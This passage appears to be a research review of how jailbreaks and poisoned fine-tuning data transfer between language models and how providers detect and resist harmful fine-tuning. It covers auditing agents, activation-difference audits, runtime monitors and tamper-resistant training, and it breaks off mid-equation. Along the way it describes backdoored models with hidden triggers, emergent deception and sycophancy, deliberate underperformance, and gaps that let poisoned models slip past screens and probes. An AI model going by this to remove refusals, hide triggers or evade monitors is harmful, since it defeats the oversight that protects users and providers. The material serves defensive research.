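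Researchers use the word "transfer" for two different things. A prompt transfers if a jailbreak that works on model A also works on model B, with no change to either model's weights. A training set transfers if fine-tuning on it does similar damage to both. For a dataset $D$, that means comparing

$$S(A_D)-S(A) \quad\text{with}\quad S(B_D)-S(B),$$

where $S$ is a model's average StrongREJECT score and $A_D$ is model A after fine-tuning on $D$.

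Jailbreak prompts can transfer between models when poisoned datasets do not, and vice versa. Model B may refuse a jailbreak that worked on model A, but fine-tuning B on examples that contain that jailbreak may still remove its refusals, because training changes how B responds. Two models may also be vulnerable to the same prompts even though fine-tuning on a particular dataset weakens refusals in only one of them.

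### Prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested prompt transfer on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten replies to each input from every model. If $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ are the StrongREJECT scores of the ten replies, the two measures they used are

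$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j s_j.$$

A jailbreak that gets nine refusals and one reply scoring 0.8 has a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. The two measures often differ greatly. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested whether a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, counting a maximum score of at least 0.5 as a success. They paired jailbreaks that succeeded on the second model with ones that failed, and calculated how often the successful jailbreak in each pair had been stronger on the first model. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They did this for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair.

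To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 everyday prompts and recorded each model's activation at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. Similarity is the overlap between the two models' lists divided by everything on either list. If the lists share $m$ prompts on average, it equals

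$$\frac{m}{200-m}.$$

Two lists of 100 neighbours that share 50 score 0.33, while two random lists would share about one and score 0.005. Comparing neighbours works even if the two models' activations differ in length and their individual numbers have no common meaning. The prompts were harmless, so the measure does not depend directly on how the models refuse.

Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it ranged from weak to strong between dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity, but only six models were that large, giving 15 distinct pairs. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer for their measurements because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look somewhat weaker on new models.

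The transfer score depends on how jailbreaks rank, not on how many succeed. If a model gives in to only 100 of the 10,329 inputs, and those are the 100 strongest on another model, the pair gets a perfect transfer score even though the first model resists 99% of the attacks. Testing one of two similar models is therefore a good way to find jailbreaks to try on the other, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will work.

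Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks deeper or wider can inflate similarity scores even when the networks have not become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement between models disappeared on global measures but remained on measures of local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists the measure Angell's team used among those that still rise with model size after correction. The choice of measure therefore looks sound, but the uncorrected values could still exaggerate the similarity of large models.

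Averaging the two directions of transfer can also hide a large difference between them. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public contest and reran them on 15 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. These were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have raised the rates. Even so, an attack's failure on a well-defended model is weak evidence that a less defended one will resist it.

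### Shared representations or similar safety training

Angell and colleagues think jailbreaks transfer because they exploit representations that models have in common. The main alternative is that developers train models to refuse in similar ways and so leave similar weaknesses. The correlation between similarity and transfer can't separate these explanations, because models from one family tend to share training data, design and safety training. An intervention on three pairs of models provided some causal evidence for the first explanation, but it also changed one model's outputs, so it did not isolate the effect of representations.

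Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that prompts can transfer perfectly between models with different representations. Suppose a model computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ turns that into an output. A second model uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$ instead, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrices cancel:

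$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Both models give the same output for every input, so any text that works on one works on the other. But adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal representation shifts the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the change that most affects the first model typically has about $1/\sqrt{H}$ of that effect on the second, or 1/64 when $H$ is 4,096.

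Although rotating a model's representations leaves every prompt's neighbours the same, applying a matrix that stretches some dimensions can change the neighbours without changing the outputs. Two models could therefore score low on Angell's similarity measure and still be vulnerable to exactly the same jailbreaks, which helps explain the wide spread among dissimilar models.

Safety training probably also affects how well attacks transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested attack prompts on 13 open models and found that the prompts transferred inconsistently. Models trained by comparing better and worse responses were much harder to break than those trained only to imitate good ones. The study used existing models, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

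*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* offers a better controlled comparison. The study started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 pre-training datasets, and made two safety-trained versions of each, changing only the order of the safety training examples. It then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. "Reliably" means that the model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and the correlations allow for sampling noise.

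| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that reliably work on one and also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with the same pre-trained weights, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only pre-training data and safety training. Pre-training data mattered more for the overall failure rate, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

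Models with the same safety training can therefore have different weaknesses. Replacing the safety data on one set of base models barely changed the advantage of shared weights, from 0.175 to 0.178. But both models in each pair still had the same safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would differ if each had been trained on different safety data. Some of the 0.779 agreement may come from the shared training, and some from prompts that are hard for almost any model to refuse.

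The internal measurements fit Gupta's argument. In one group of 12 models, those from separate pre-training runs had nearly perpendicular refusal directions, with an average cosine of −0.02, yet their failures across prompts correlated at 0.814. Models can therefore share many weaknesses without storing refusal in the same coordinates. All these models had at most a billion parameters. The automatic judge counted many refusals as failures, but human labels on four models also showed that shared weights increased agreement.

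Shared representations and similar safety training probably both contribute to transfer, but the best-supported explanation for two models failing on nearly the same prompts is that they started from the same pre-trained weights. This matters for fine-tuning services because many customers' models start from the same weights. However, the experiment changed only the order of the safety examples, and customers' datasets can differ much more.

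### Training sets

A poisoned dataset does damage by changing a model's weights, so its effect depends on the original model and how it is fine-tuned. Tests on several model families, such as TamperBench, show that harmful fine-tuning works widely when researchers search for the most damaging settings for each model. They provide less evidence about whether one dataset, used in the same way, does equal damage to every model.

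*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared the effects of the same data on two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In both models, fine-tuning on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code made attacks succeed more often, and adding harmful examples made the problem worse. Two models are too few to show how much the size of the effect varies.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets with one procedure. They studied emergent misalignment and tested eight behaviours, including deception and giving dangerous help. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their measure is

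$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5.

| Model | Average over eight behaviours | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 |
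| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The effect ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the possible increase, with no clear relationship to model size. Model family did not reliably predict the effect either, as the three Qwen models ranged from 0.001 to 0.236. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good responses. These models barely changed, so the bad responses, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself, caused most of the misalignment.

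The two extreme results need some caution. Qwen3.8-27B's apparent resistance may come from the team's use of LoRA, which adjusted the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers because the others use a different design. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The team also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

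Models with similar averages can still be affected differently. The two Gemma 3 models had nearly the same average, but sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose by 11.6% of the possible increase in the larger model and 0.5% in the smaller. An average over 13 datasets also doesn't show whether the same dataset is worst for both models, so two models that are equally vulnerable to one kind of attack may react differently to a particular training set.

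One reason is that the same responses may be new to one model and familiar to another. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers to a dataset's questions did much less damage than fine-tuning it on the dataset's original answers. The style of the data can matter as much as its content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models towards bad behaviour and back. The models appeared to recover rapidly, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length.

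Subliminal learning is a more extreme case. A "student" model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from number sequences written by a "teacher" model that has it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral, the family that changed most in Domingues's tests. A model that resists one kind of training data may be very sensitive to another. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so a result can fail to carry over even between two ways of training the same model.

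*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally influence small and large models in consistent ways, which supports using small models to predict the effects of data on large ones. However, models about 370 times smaller than the target predicted poorly. The paper did not cover refusals, so a developer would still need to check whether refusals follow the same pattern.

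### What a tester can infer about an untested model

A tester can estimate a new model's overall vulnerability from relatively few questions if others have already tested many models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected replies to the same prompts from 82 models by 24 providers. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the distances between these lists to place the models on a map. A tester can then predict a new model's attack success rate from its position on the map and the known rates of the other models.

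The method combined this prediction with the success rate on the few prompts the new model had answered. The new model's own results got 17% of the weight with one prompt and 84% with 50. Five prompts were enough to beat a guess based on the average for models from the same provider. The method also ranked models by predicted vulnerability. With 50 prompts instead of the 2,622 in a full test, the ranking scored 0.94 on a measure of how well it picked out the most vulnerable quarter, while guessing would score about 0.25. Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing the models as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester could do some of this screening without asking for anything dangerous.

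Defences also transferred better between models that were close together on the map. Helm and colleagues placed an example of a refusal before each prompt and compared ways of choosing which other model to take a successful example from. Using one from the nearest model cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a model from the same provider. The gap shrank to 0.9 points when a language model, rather than a search for refusal phrases, graded the replies. The defence also reduced the share of harmless prompts that models answered, from 73% to 41% when they used their own best examples.

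This kind of screening could easily miss a poisoned model with conditional behaviour. Such a model may answer ordinary prompts much as the original does and end up beside it on the map. Its position would then predict a low success rate.

A jailbreak that works on a closely related model, especially one with the same pre-trained weights, should be among the first that a tester tries. If the model being tested refuses it, that refusal is little evidence of how the model will respond to other jailbreaks. To find out how a particular dataset affects a particular model, a tester needs to examine that model after training it on that data, preferably over several training runs, because results from a surrogate model cannot yet replace this test.

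## Detecting poisoned datasets and altered models

A company that fine-tunes models for customers has four chances to catch a harmful job. It can screen the customer's data before training, test the finished model, compare that model with the original, and monitor how people use it. Later checks can use more evidence, but monitoring starts only once the customer is already using the model.

### Screening the data

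The simplest screen runs each training example through a filter for harmful text. This catches openly harmful data with little computation, but it cannot catch every attack, because a dataset can teach a model something that no single example shows. Filters also flag harmless data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary questions and answers. One of the flagged examples was a passage about the nature of death.

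Reading the dataset as a whole doesn't solve the problem either, because neither leading language models nor human annotators can reliably predict what unintended behaviour a dataset will cause (*From Data to Behavior*, 2026). To measure how hard this is, Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some deliberately flawed, and tested the models for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Forecasters then had to predict from the data which kinds would become noticeably more common in each model.

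The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a case where the misbehaviour increased gets a higher risk score than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read 100 examples and gave a probability.

Chen and colleagues' own system scored 0.801. A language model searches the dataset and rates how consistently and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A small statistical model then combines those ratings with how often fine-tuning causes that kind of misbehaviour in general and how often the model being fine-tuned already shows it.

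A score of 0.801 is good enough to decide which datasets to look at first, but individual forecasts are unreliable. The average squared difference between the system's probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 or 0, was 0.134. Always forecasting 22%, which is about the share of test cases that showed an increase, would have scored about 0.17.

The team also used the system to remove examples from a set of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training dataset. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Models trained on the remainder usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misbehaviour. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

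Instead of judging the text of an example, a developer can calculate how training on it would change the model. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$, and $g(u)$ the gradient on a known unsafe response $u$. A small update of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the loss on $u$ as follows:

$$L_u\big(\theta-\eta\,g(z)\big)\approx L_u(\theta)-\eta\,g(z)\cdot g(u).$$

If the product $g(z)\cdot g(u)$ is large and positive, training on $z$ also makes the unsafe response more likely, even if $z$ is on an unrelated topic.

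Calculating a gradient for every example used to be too slow for large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a small model and compressed the results. They processed all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They then removed the 20% of examples closest to a collection of unsafe responses, trained three small models on the rest, and measured how often an automated jailbreak attack succeeded.

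| Model | Trained on all the data | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge, which read the text of each example, hardly helped. The gradient method helped more, and the model lost little ability. However, the method removes a fixed share of any dataset, including a clean one, so a provider can't use it to determine whether a particular upload is poisoned. Also, nobody had deliberately poisoned Tülu 3.

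Reddy and colleagues also tried the method on insecure code, which can make models trained on it misbehave far outside programming. The method ranked an insecure example above a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% in a Qwen model. These tests used models that had already trained on the insecure code, along with examples of their harmful answers. A provider has neither before training, so this result mainly supports using gradients to trace a known problem back to its source.

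The risk also depends on the model. In tests for *DataShield* (2026), which filters examples by their effect on a model's internal states, training on Alpaca severely weakened the safety of Qwen2.5 but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. A screen that scores only the data would rate Alpaca the same for both models.

### Testing the fine-tuned model

After fine-tuning, the provider can send the model a standard set of harmful requests and compare its refusal rate with the original model's. This can reveal a general loss of safety, but it can miss harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

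A tester can also ask the model what it has learned, but models answer such questions unreliably. To improve their answers, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, one per copy, then trained a single LoRA adapter that made the copies describe their habits when asked. The adapter also works on other models fine-tuned from the same original model.

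The team tested the method on nine models they had covertly altered to comply with harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success if any of five guesses about the change was right. The method succeeded in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

That rate covers only altered models, and Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter has a high false positive rate. When a model has no hidden habit, the adapter tends to make it describe one from the adapter's own training. In another test, the adapter produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did deliberately underperform, and in 15.8% of responses from models that did not. A tester can investigate such a report, but it is weak evidence by itself.

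### Auditing agents

A person investigating a suspicious fine-tuning job would use what they find in the data to decide what to look for in the model, and vice versa. Egler and colleagues automated this process with an auditing agent, a language model that uses software tools and chooses its own next step.

The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models. It could run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to something it found in the data. It could also write short programs. At the end of each audit, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

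Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 GPT models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial and reproduced published attacks, and five were benign. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set. For the adversarial models, the table shows the share of audits that the agent flagged when the team set the threshold to allow a given false positive rate.

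| Tools the agent could use | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught 56.2% of adversarial fine-tunes with all its tools, compared with 23.1% with only the data and 19.4% with only the standard benchmark. It caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. The adapted benchmark made a large difference because the agent could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model.

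The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from one false alarm in 100 benign audits, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 100 audits covered only five models. With all tools, raising the threshold from 9 to 10 removed the one false alarm but cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

Some of the agent's high scores for benign models were arguably right. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. The agent was less justified in treating a dataset about proteins and disease as false medical information. "Benign" here describes the customer's intentions, so a provider that also wants to find accidental damage would count some of these high scores as correct. But a capable auditor can sometimes jailbreak a model that fine-tuning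 hasn't harmed, which would make a safe fine-tuning job look dangerous.

Egler and colleagues improved detection by running ten audits of each fine-tuning job and giving the reports to another agent, which could investigate further before setting the final score. When the agents could only read the training data and query both models, this method caught 49.4% of adversarial fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

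A single audit of that simple kind cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a review would therefore cost at least $10, and audits with more tools cost more. The detection rate also varied by auditing model, at 16.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 20.3% for Sonnet 4 with the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate. Both models are now old, so a current one might do better, although attackers can also use newer models.

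### False alarms and human review

Even a 1% false positive rate causes trouble when malicious jobs are rare. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. At the rates above, the auditor catches about 56 of them and misses 44. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, which is 999. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{56}{56+999}\approx 5\%.$$

If $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are malicious, TPR the share of those that the auditor catches and FPR its false positive rate, the general formula is

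$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The answer depends heavily on $\pi$. If 1% of jobs were malicious instead of 0.1%, about 36% of alarms would be correct.

An alarm in the first case raises the chance that a job is malicious from 0.1% to about 5%. That justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for rejecting the job, because rejecting every flagged job would turn away 999 harmless ones to stop 56 malicious ones.

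If people review the alarms instead, they will examine about 19 jobs for each malicious one they find. At an hour per job, the reviews will take 1,055 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. Reviewers who see one harmless job after another may also start approving jobs too quickly. An auditing agent can help by showing its evidence, such as a harmful request that the original model refused and the fine-tuned one answered, which a reviewer can check much faster than a bare score of 9.

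Providers can also reserve human review for uncertain cases, as far as their published rules allow. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a probe of a model's internal states with two thresholds. The provider rejects a dataset that scores above the higher threshold and runs further checks on one that scores between the two.

If a second check had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would leave about 32 malicious jobs and 10 harmless ones flagged, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be correct. But it would miss almost half of the malicious jobs that the first check caught. In practice, similar auditors are likely to flag the same harmless jobs by mistake, so the second check should use different evidence.

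The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for half of the alarms to be correct after a single check. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor's rate is this low, researchers would need more than 5,000 audits of different harmless jobs without one false alarm, so tests on five benign models are far too few.

### Comparing the model with the original

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows what fine-tuning changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) searches a list of tasks for those where the two models' next-token predictions differ most, then compares sample answers. This doesn't require access to the weights. But the list has to include the affected task, and harmless fine-tuning also changes the predictions, often in ways that are hard to distinguish from the effects of poisoning.

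With access to the weights, an auditor can compare activations instead. The method of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, doesn't require the training data or any guess about its subject. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference:

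$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{old}}_j(x_i)\Big),$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $x_i$ and $N$ is the number of texts. Differences caused by particular texts mostly cancel out, leaving whatever fine-tuning added to all of them.

They interpreted $\bar\delta_j$ in two ways. First, they translated it into the words it makes most likely, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. Second, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

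Minder and colleagues tested how much this evidence helps by giving it to a GPT-5 agent and asking it to identify the training aim of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

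These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input. When the researchers replaced the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested this way also became better at predicting ordinary text.

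The method's main weakness is that the trace fades when the training data covers many subjects, because there is no single theme to bias the model. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. An auditor who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that the fine-tuning was harmless.

A clear trace doesn't prove harm either. It shows what subject the model was trained on, and most customers fine-tune on a narrow subject for ordinary reasons. The trace is more useful as evidence when it conflicts with the customer's stated purpose for the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a related method that describes the differences in sentences. The method named the secret word for most models trained to play a word-guessing game, but the tests covered only narrow training aims that the researchers already knew.

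*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same set of altered models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B for the study. Each model had a planted conditional behaviour, such as bringing up whales when a certain phrase appeared. Some methods compared outputs or activations. Others subtracted the original weights from the new ones, found the directions of greatest change, and translated them into words.

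The best weight-based method ranked a word for the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 test settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to pick it out of many lists.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each altered model, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls. One method ranked the trigger phrase just as highly in a control where the phrase had no effect. The method had identified a phrase the model learned to recognise, so an auditor would still have to test whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour. None of the methods they tested resisted every attempt at concealment, which is a good reason to use more than one.

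### Monitoring a model in use

A provider that hosts the fine-tuned model can keep monitoring it after release. If earlier checks missed a conditional behaviour, the provider may catch it when a user triggers it.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor that measures how closely a model's activations for each incoming message line up with the directions in which fine-tuning changed its weights most. The monitor learns the normal range for each direction from ordinary traffic and flags any message with a measurement outside that range. In nine set-ups with planted triggers, it flagged 93–100% of the triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%.

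The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. If ordinary messages arrive in random order, the newest of $n$ messages has a chance of at most $2/n$ of setting a new high or low along a given direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. In a model with 32 layers, the method tracks 1,280 directions, so this limit drops below 1% after about 256,000 messages. The actual rate can be much lower because many directions vary together. At a 1% rate, a service handling a million messages a day would still get 10,000 false alarms a day.

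This monitor works best on sharp, unusual changes. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested it on three models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, and it detected questions about those topics 36–95% of the time. It needs the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and it can't detect a behaviour until a user triggers it.

Many providers use simpler monitors, such as probes trained to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. Fine-tuning can make these probes less accurate because it changes the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, then tested the same probes after various updates to the models. Depending on the type of fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in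 about 1–3% of cases.

Some probes held up much better than others. Across all the updates, performance dropped by a large amount in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming.

The information usually survived in the model, but the probe's direction was slightly off. Duan corrected this by aligning the new activations with the old ones, which repaired all 111 degraded cases selected for repair and required no newly labelled examples. The fine-tuning in these tests taught ordinary instruction-following, safety or privacy skills, so the repair might work less well after malicious fine-tuning. A provider that relies on such probes should retest them on every fine-tuned model before customers use it.

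## Training methods that try to preserve refusals

A provider can reject a fine-tuning job it detects as harmful, but this does not help a customer whose harmless data happens to weaken the model's refusals, or the developer of an open-weight model, who never sees the job. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that keep refusals in place during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. Huang and colleagues judge such a defence by whether the fine-tuned model still gives few harmful answers and does the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence.

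A developer can strengthen a model before releasing it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can also change the fine-tuning algorithm, or repair the resulting model before anyone uses it. Hossain and colleagues point out that these last two defences require central control of fine-tuning, so only defences that the developer put into the weights can help an open-weight model.

### Strengthening a model before release

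These defences don't need access to the data that people later use for fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* gives this as a reason for fine-tuning services to use them too, because a filter can miss data that weakens refusals without being openly harmful.

Booster, one of the best-known examples, simulates a small attack during safety training. Let $L_{\text{align}}$ be the ordinary loss on safe and useful responses, and $L_h$ the loss on a set of harmful answers that the developer keeps for this purpose. At each step, the software works out the weights $\theta'$ that one harmful update would produce. It then trains the real model to minimise

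$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta')\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The bracket measures how much progress the harmful update makes. If the update lowers the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.0, the bracket is 1.0, and if it lowers the loss only to 3.9, the bracket is 0.1. Training therefore favours weights from which a harmful update achieves little.

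A real attacker can make far more than one update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and discards the copy. It then trains the original model on safe responses with the loss

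$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low only if the model would still respond safely with the harmful change added to its weights. The second keeps the unaltered model safe, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. After several updates, the software calculates a new $\delta$ from the updated model and starts again. Reusing each $\delta$ avoids simulating a long attack before every update, which would take too much computation.

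The paper compared PATCHER with ordinary safety training and three earlier defences on a small Qwen model: Booster, Vaccine and TAR. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training so that refusals become less sensitive to such changes. TAR simulates multi-step attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that succeeded after an attacker fine-tuned all the weights on each of three harmful datasets.

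| Safety training | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Booster did about as well as ordinary safety training, and Vaccine and TAR did worse. On the first dataset, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 67.5% compared with the next-best method, which is the figure given in its abstract. On the third, it cut the rate by only 6%.

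Some defences instead try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss and the loss on ordinary tasks point in opposing directions, so a step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Another method, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

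*A Few Steps Further* surveyed fifteen defences that developers can apply before release and found that all of them share the weakness of assuming a limited attacker, such as one who makes only a small change to the weights or trains only briefly. Nothing maintains the protection once the weights are public. SEAM's gradients oppose each other at release, but they may stop doing so after enough updates.

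### Restraining change during fine-tuning

A provider that runs the training itself can keep the restraint in force throughout. Because refusals depend so heavily on the opening words of a reply, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}\right).$$

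Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's probability for the target token, $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint at position $t$.

The gradient shows more clearly what this loss does. It is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's contribution multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+R_t^{\,\beta_t}},$$

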